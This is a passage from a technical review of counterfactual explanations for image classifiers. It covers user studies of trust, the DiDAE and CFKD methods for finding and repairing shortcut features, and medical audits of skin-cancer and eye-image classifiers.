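Most counterfactual methods search for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision. Delaney and colleagues tested whether people would make similar changes if they created counterfactuals themselves. They took 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misread and gave 42 students a simple drawing tool. If the classifier had read a 5 as a 3, for example, the students had to edit the picture so that the classifier would label it a 5. Four computer methods produced counterfactuals for the same digits.

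The students made larger changes than three of the four methods, and their digits looked more like typical members of the correct class. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. Their edits were smaller than the other students' but still larger than those of the three methods. A smaller trial with five people and quick sketches showed why the difference matters. When the classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the programs altered a few pixels in ways that were hard to see.

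The drawings in Delaney and colleagues' experiment show how people picture a 5 or a helicopter. This is a narrower finding than the one they infer, that people prefer explanations close to a typical example of the other class. The students knew the correct answer but not how the classifier worked, and they were trying to correct its mistake. Nobody then used the drawings to predict the classifier's answers, so we don't know whether they explain it better than a small edit does. They would probably explain it worse if the classifier relied on a shortcut. For example, if it detected smiles from a copyright tag, someone asked to make an unsmiling face smile would draw a mouth, not the tag. The result is still a good reason to make counterfactuals large enough to see.

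### Confidence in wrong answers

An explanation can make people more confident without making them better judges. What matters in practice is whether they trust the classifier more when it is right than when it is wrong:

$$D=\bar c_{\text{right}}-\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $\bar c_{\text{right}}$ is people's average confidence in the classifier's correct answers, and $\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$ is their average confidence in its mistakes. An explanation that raises both by the same amount makes people trust the classifier more without helping them tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

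*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) allows this comparison. On a scale from 1 to 5, two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 findings by a chest X-ray classifier, half of which were false alarms. They saw each X-ray once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with an animated counterfactual and a heatmap of its changes. With the counterfactual, their confidence rose by 0.15 points for correct findings (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 for false alarms (p = 0.57), so $D$ rose by only 0.11 points. For lung masses, $D$ rose by 0.40 points because confidence in the false alarms fell. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, an implanted medical device, for a mass, and the radiologists could see this because the animation shrank the port.

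The radiologists found the counterfactuals more intuitive and felt more confident that the classifier was using the correct feature. One of them also came to suspect that the classifier recognised a collapsed lung by the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Explanations should make such discoveries possible, but the study did not check whether the suspicion was correct. It also had only two readers and no condition without explanations, so the small overall gain is hard to generalise.

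Other medical studies test how well the explanation fits medical knowledge. *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2021) compares its counterfactual X-rays with clinical measurements of disease. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), radiologists judged whether counterfactuals from a method based on StylEx were clinically relevant. Such tests can show that a counterfactual is medically plausible, but not that it is faithful to the classifier. If a classifier relied on the chest tube, for example, radiologists would rightly call a faithful counterfactual clinically irrelevant.

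People's satisfaction and trust also don't always reflect how well they understand a classifier. In the pneumonia experiment by Mertes and colleagues, people with counterfactuals were more satisfied and predicted the classifier better. The LIME group's predictions were much worse, but its trust did not differ significantly from theirs. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words made people trust a text classifier more even when the highlighting was random. Delaney and colleagues describe a study of a simulated app for people with diabetes, in which counterfactual explanations of the app's insulin advice did not improve people's knowledge, and people followed the advice even when it was wrong.

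Explanations can instead reduce trust in a classifier if they expose an obvious fault. Alqaraawi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, who trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted it less after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow.

### A fair comparison

None of these experiments compares heatmaps, counterfactuals and written explanations side by side, or shows whether combining them helps. An experiment that does so should first compare the kinds of explanation without letting the quality of the software affect the result. For the smile classifier, researchers could prepare heatmaps, counterfactuals and sentences that all correctly point to the copyright tag. If people do not benefit from correct explanations, better software won't help them. A second round could use the real output of particular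 methods, including its mistakes.

The experiment needs two classifiers with different shortcuts, because heatmaps are good at revealing a tag in the corner but not a shortcut such as lip colour. Before anyone takes part, the researchers should change one feature at a time, as Sixt and colleagues did, to confirm what each classifier uses.

To study combinations, the researchers can switch each explanation on or off independently, which gives eight groups:

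| Group | Heatmap | Counterfactual | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | – | – | – |
| 2 | Yes | – | – |
| 3 | – | Yes | – |
| 4 | – | – | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | – |
| 6 | Yes | – | Yes |
| 7 | – | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone sees the same example photographs and the classifier's answers, so the control group can look for patterns on its own. A ninth group should see all three explanations pointing convincingly to the wrong feature, such as the shape of the mouth. Comparing this group with the control group shows how much harm a plausible but unfaithful explanation does.

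The experiment could run as follows:

1. Participants watch a short introduction and answer questions about it. The researchers fix the rules for excluding people, the main outcome and the statistical tests in advance.
2. Participants study the examples, with whatever explanations their group receives.
3. They predict the classifier's answers for 24 new photographs without any explanations.
4. They mark each feature on a list as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The list includes features that it ignores, such as the background, to catch false suspicions.
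5. They rate their confidence in several of the classifier's answers, half of them wrong, and say how satisfied they were with the explanations.

The main outcome should be the number of correct predictions in step 3. For the classifier with the tag, the 24 photographs would be split equally among the four combinations of smile and tag. If the classifier relies only on the tag, someone who understands this gets all 24 right, and someone who goes by the mouth or always gives the same answer gets 12.

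The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. If $d$ is the difference between two conditions divided by the typical spread of individual scores, an experiment needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each condition for an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 0.05 level. The heatmaps in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues had an effect of about 0.51, which calls for around 61 people with maps and 61 without, almost twice as many as took part. With 40 people in each of the eight groups, half of them assigned to each shortcut, every kind of explanation would have 80 people with it and 80 without it for each shortcut. This is enough to detect an effect of about 0.45. Testing whether two explanations together do more than the sum of their separate effects takes about four times as many people for an effect of the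 same size.

The ratings from step 5 belong in a separate analysis. If the ninth group is as satisfied as the group with three correct explanations but predicts the classifier's decisions less accurately than the control group, then people's satisfaction with an explanation doesn't show how well they understand the classifier.

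## Finding a shortcut and repairing the classifier

Anyone deciding whether to use a classifier needs to know what it relies on across thousands of pictures, too many to study one explanation at a time. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), an older method, computes a heatmap for every picture and groups similar heatmaps, so a cluster with a bright bottom right corner could point to a copyright tag. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with data in which very few pictures break the link between shortcut and class. DiDAE, the fast editing method that Bender and colleagues published in October 2026, instead starts from a long list of possible features and tests which of them change the classifier's decisions.

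### Testing thousands of directions

DiDAE uses a frozen encoder, a pretrained network such as CLIP that turns a picture $x$ into a vector $z$ and that DiDAE leaves unchanged. A dictionary contains directions $v_k$ in the space of these vectors, each of which ideally corresponds to one visible property. The coefficient $c_k$ measures how strongly property $k$ is present:

$$z\approx\bar z+\sum_k c_k v_k$$

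Here $\bar z$ is the average vector. For everyday photographs, Bender and colleagues took a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, which a sparse autoencoder had learned from CLIP's vectors. To find the directions that a classifier uses, the program goes through five steps:

1. Fit a linear formula $P(z)=w^\top z+b$ that predicts the classifier's margin, the score of one class minus that of the other. A penalty gives most directions a weight of zero, and the rest become candidates.
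2. For each photograph and candidate, move the vector towards the other class: $z'=z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k$. The new coefficient $c'_k$ is the lowest or highest value that occurs in a set of real photographs.
3. Check whether this move is long enough to change the sign of $P$, and skip the photograph if it isn't.
4. Turn $z'$ into a picture with a diffusion model. The model reuses noise computed from the original photograph, which preserves details such as pose and layout.
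5. Give the picture to the real classifier, and encode it again to see whether $c_k$ has moved in the intended direction.

The third step needs only a division. The move crosses the boundary if

$$|c'_k-c_k|\;\ge\;\left|\frac{P(z)}{w^\top v_k}\right|$$

In a made-up example, $P(z)=1.2$ and $w^\top v_k=0.4$, so the coefficient has to fall by 3, and its lowest value in real photographs is 0. If the coefficient starts at 5, it can fall far enough, and the program draws the picture. If it starts at 2, it would have to fall to -1, so the program skips this photograph.

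The limit in step 2 replaces a fixed step size, which would barely change some pictures and make others unrealistic. An earlier version by Bender and Morik moved each vector to the mirror-image position, whether or not real photographs had such values. But because the limit applies to one coefficient at a time, it can still allow rare combinations of common features, such as a strong jet of water in a city street.

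DiDAE is fast because none of these steps computes a gradient through the diffusion model. It made 14.3 counterfactuals per second for the blond-hair classifier, compared with 0.02 for SCE. On microscope images of tissue, which need a larger generator, it made 0.35 per second, about 17 times as many as SCE.

### When a flip counts

A changed decision is not enough in step 5, because the diffusion model's picture may not match the new vector. If the vector is changed to reduce the rail track and the model also redraws the train, the classifier may change its decision because of the train. Counting this flip would wrongly attribute the change to the tracks. Bender and colleagues therefore count a flip as verified only if the encoder also shows that the intended coefficient moved the right way. In their test with fireboats and lifeboats, the linear formula predicted 444 flips for the water jet.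 The real classifier changed its decision on 109 of the pictures, and in 92 of these the water-jet coefficient had also moved as intended.

The check is still fairly weak because it tests only the direction of the movement. A tiny change in the intended coefficient passes even if another property changed much more. A useful control would be to make equally long moves in random directions and count how often the decision flips.

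The ranking did well on an artificial task with a known answer. Each picture contained several three-digit numbers, and the classifier had to detect 128, but 713 was a planted shortcut. The directions for these two numbers were the top two of about 1,000, and no other direction had a verified flip.

### Freight cars and rail tracks

Bender and colleagues then looked for a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their classifier distinguished freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs. It was one linear layer on top of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network, so it used a different encoder from the dictionary.

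The most active direction in these photographs is called "trains", which doesn't distinguish the two classes because both show trains. The ranking by verified flips put "bin" first, rail tracks second with 40 flips, and graffiti third. Only four of the 6,144 directions had any verified flips. Other researchers had already reported that ImageNet classifiers associate graffiti with freight cars, but the finding about tracks was new.

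The names come from an automatic tool and can be misleading. "Bin" actually changes the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the class. "Tracks" refers to a central view along a track into the distance, not to rails anywhere in the picture. The edited pictures often contain no car, and the classifier labels the empty track "freight car". This shows that the view along the track is enough to produce that label. It is weaker evidence that tracks mislead the classifier when a passenger car is in view, because neither class is correct for an empty track. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that many edits on ImageNet recompose the whole scene, and suspect that the generator has to jump between very different kinds of photograph.

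Someone also has to decide which directions are shortcuts. For the ImageNet classifiers, Bender, the paper's first author, did this by comparing pictures from before and after each edit. That is reasonable for a demonstration, and most people would agree that a view along a track doesn't define a freight car. But Bender knew what the method was supposed to find, and the paper reports no second judge. Bender and colleagues call for a blinded study of unfiltered counterfactuals.

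### Retraining with the original label

The repair procedure is called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). It needs the classifier, a method of generating counterfactuals, and a teacher, which can be a person or a program. For each training photograph, the method generates a counterfactual that changes the classifier's decision. The teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that should determine the class has changed:

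| What the counterfactual changed | Teacher's verdict | What happens to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shortcut | False counterfactual | It joins the training data with the original label |
| The feature that should count | True counterfactual | The 2026 version discards it |

Suppose the classifier correctly labels a man with a copyright tag as "smiling". The counterfactual removes the tag, and the classifier's label changes to "not smiling". The teacher sees that the man is still smiling, so the new picture is added to the training data with the label "smiling". Smiling faces without a tag were rare in the original data, and the counterfactuals supply more of them. With enough of these examples, the tag no longer predicts the label, and the classifier has to learn something else. Calling this counterfactual "false" is slightly confusing, because it faithfully explains a classifier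 that uses the wrong feature.

The original version, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, added true counterfactuals to the training data as well as false ones, labeling the true ones with the target class. For the smiling man, a true counterfactual would show him with a straight face and be labeled "not smiling". The October 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues still describes adding true counterfactuals in its text, but its printed algorithm adds only the false ones.

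Judging every picture takes the teacher a long time, so Bender and colleagues have the teacher judge each DiDAE direction once, from a collage of examples. With ten directions, three classifiers and 100 pictures per combination, the teacher makes ten decisions instead of 3,000. Each decision can safely be applied to all three classifiers only if they have the same task, since hair colour is the right feature for recognising blond people but may be a shortcut for recognising women.

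It is also hard to know when to stop retraining. Ordinary validation photographs usually contain the same shortcut as the training photographs, so a classifier that uses it still looks accurate. The October 2025 paper proposes feedback accuracy, the share of the validation photographs' counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. If the classifier has stopped using the tag, its counterfactuals should change the mouth rather than the tag.

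### How much the repair of the railway classifier achieved

One round of CFKD on the tracks direction raised the railway classifier's accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, averaged over four groups (freight and passenger cars with and without tracks). The error fell from 3.6% to 2.8%, a repair gain of $0.8/3.6$, or about 22.2% of the errors. Bender and colleagues report 21.6%. Rounding can explain the difference, since the rounded accuracies are consistent with any gain between about 20% and 25%.

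Removing a fifth of the errors is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the groups are tiny. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. In an average over four groups, one of those 28 freight cars contributes $1/(4\times28)$, or 0.9 percentage points. If these are the photographs behind the average, as they seem to be, the whole improvement is smaller than the effect of classifying one more of those freight cars correctly. Judging by these figures, the tracks also seem to have rarely caused mistakes before the repair.

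When the generator turns a picture of a passenger car into one of an empty track, the repair may also add that picture to the training data with the label "passenger car". The filter for unrealistic pictures may not catch it, because an empty track can look real. The classifier would then learn to associate empty tracks with passenger cars, which might weaken the shortcut without teaching the classifier anything about cars.

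The repair of the fireboat classifier is more convincing because the shortcut was stronger and accuracy improved mostly where one would expect, on photographs without a water jet. Accuracy on these rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while accuracy on photographs with a jet rose from 98.8% to 99.3%.

Bender and colleagues also tried deleting the unwanted direction from the encoder's vectors, using linear classifiers that take these vectors directly as input, but this removed fewer errors than CFKD. On Square, the artificial task in which the background is the shortcut, deletion removed 53.4% of the errors and CFKD removed 84.7%. For blond hair, the figures were 22.6% and 70.6%. The researchers explain that an encoder spreads a property over several overlapping directions, so deleting one leaves traces in the others. Training on the new pictures teaches the classifier to ignore the property wherever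 it appears.

### Comparison with methods that need group labels

Most other repair methods need group labels, which record for every photograph whether the shortcut is present. Somebody must therefore already know what the shortcut is. The October 2025 paper compares CFKD with four of these methods:

- GroupDRO trains the classifier to do as well as possible on the group where it does worst.
- DFR retrains only the last layer, using a small set of photographs in which all groups are equally common.
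- P-ClArC finds the direction of the shortcut inside the classifier and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the classifier for responding to it.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the groups. The follicle task comes from a real toxicity test, in which a classifier has to distinguish two stages of egg follicles in rat ovaries. The classifier should judge by the layers of cells around the egg, but mature follicles also tend to be bigger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the images.

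| Task | No repair | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | **94.5** |
| Smile with tag | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | **79.6** |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | **79.1** |
| Cancer tissue | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | **81.3** | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | **83.9** |

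CFKD did best on four of the five tasks, though by only 1.6 percentage points on blond hair. Bender and colleagues argue that the comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage, because the other methods received perfect group labels. But CFKD also had privileged information, because in most of these experiments its teacher was a classifier trained on additional data without the artificial link between shortcut and class. A company that had such data could train its own classifier on them instead of using CFKD. The results show what CFKD can do with a very good teacher. In a separate test on Square with a weaker shortcut, a human teacher also improved the classifier, but less than the automatic teacher did.

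CFKD has a clearer advantage when the training data contain no exceptions, for example when every smiling face has a tag and no unsmiling face does. DFR then can't build a balanced set of photographs, and RR-ClArC can't be used either. CFKD can generate the missing combinations, and it still worked on Square and the smile classifier as long as the generator could produce those combinations.

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with little training data and also found CFKD the most consistent method. They ran the four other methods both with correct group labels and with labels from SpRAy. They found that a validation set with only a few exceptions is unreliable for choosing a method's settings. They call their work a reproducibility study, but Bender is the lead developer of CFKD, so an independent comparison would still be valuable.

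### Dermatologists and five skin-cancer classifiers

In medicine, it can take an expert to recognise a shortcut. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to interpret counterfactuals for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps. The work later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

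For each photograph, a GAN produced one version that the classifier judged benign and another that it judged malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original, so if the generator always blurred the skin a little, both would be blurred. The researchers also changed how the generator learned. The method they started from required a "malignant" version to look like the real photographs that the classifier called malignant, which encourages changes the classifier doesn't use. Their new method only requires it to look like a real photograph of any kind.

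The dermatologists examined pairs based on 100 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument) and 92 ordinary photographs. They did not know which version was which or which classifier the images belonged to. They first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers turned these descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs.

The most frequent difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the pairs also differed in ways that have little to do with the lesion:

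- Hair on the surrounding skin usually made a dermatoscope image look more benign to the classifiers.
- Visible grooves in the surrounding skin made two of the classifiers lean towards benign.
- A pinker image made some classifiers lean towards benign and others towards malignant.

DeGrave and colleagues suspect that saliency maps would have missed most of what they found, because many of these properties overlap or extend over the whole picture. They tested the effect of pinkness without a generative model, using a simple program to shift the colours of 20,260 dermatoscope images. The classifiers' outputs changed as the counterfactuals had suggested. Pinker images looked more benign to a classifier called DeepDerm and more malignant to Scanoma, one of the apps. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a different lamp or camera setting could plausibly change some diagnoses.

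No comparable program can add skin grooves without changing anything else, so the evidence for most of the other properties still depends on the generator. For instance, darker surrounding skin shifted all five classifiers' predictions towards malignant in ordinary photographs. This could reflect skin tone, lighting or both, because the generator may change them together. DeGrave and colleagues point out that either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce it less accurately.

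### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of images in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They applied StylEx, the GAN method that shows one visible property at a time, to eight tasks with retinal photographs, outer-eye photographs and chest X-rays. The panel that interpreted the results included doctors, social scientists and engineers.

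Some of the properties were well-known signs of disease. For cataracts, the animations showed the spokes that form in a clouded lens, and for abnormal chest X-rays, they showed an enlarged left side of the heart. These results are a useful check that the method can find signs doctors already know.

Other properties had no such medical explanation. One classifier predicted from a photograph of the eye whether a person had a low level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Thicker eyeliner made it more likely to predict a low level. It also made the classifier more likely to classify the person as female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. The panel therefore suspected that the classifier was using eyeliner as a proxy for sex and age.

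An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 12% of 1,000 women and 4% of 1,000 men have low haemoglobin, and that half of the women and none of the men wear eyeliner, regardless of their health:

| Group | People | Low haemoglobin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with eyeliner | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Women without eyeliner | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Men | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Everyone without eyeliner | 1,500 | 100 | 6.7% |

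In the whole group, people with eyeliner are nearly twice as likely to have low haemoglobin as people without it, although among women the rate is the same with or without eyeliner. A classifier trained on these pictures may therefore learn to use eyeliner. If it does, a counterfactual that adds eyeliner correctly shows what raises the classifier's estimate. But putting on eyeliner doesn't change anyone's haemoglobin, and the counterfactual picture can't show whether a property is a sign of the disease or merely common among people who have it.

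The way a dataset was collected can create such correlations too. Older people often have a pale ring around the cornea, and their blood sugar also tends to be higher. Yet a classifier for high blood sugar gave lower estimates when the ring was thicker. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers the sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. The classifier also had an AUC of only 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it is an uncertain guide to the disease.

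Lang and colleagues present the panel's interpretations as hypotheses and state that their results do not establish causes. Researchers can test some of these hypotheses with further data. For example, if eyeliner only stands in for sex and age, it should not predict low haemoglobin among women of the same age. Even if the link remains in that group, some other factor may cause both, and data from one clinic can't show whether the link would hold in another.

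This matters for repair because the teacher in CFKD has to decide which properties the classifier may use. Eyeliner is easy to judge, but brown spots on the skin around a mole are harder. DeGrave and colleagues note that they are not part of any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they can indicate years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor. Treating them as a shortcut might remove useful information, while accepting them might leave the classifier relying on a property that fails on other patients.

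The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier called it abnormal. The panel suspected that this was because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and exposure varies more in those images. Lang and colleagues suggest splitting the data and training one classifier on portable X-rays and another on standard ones, so that neither can use the type of X-ray to predict abnormality.
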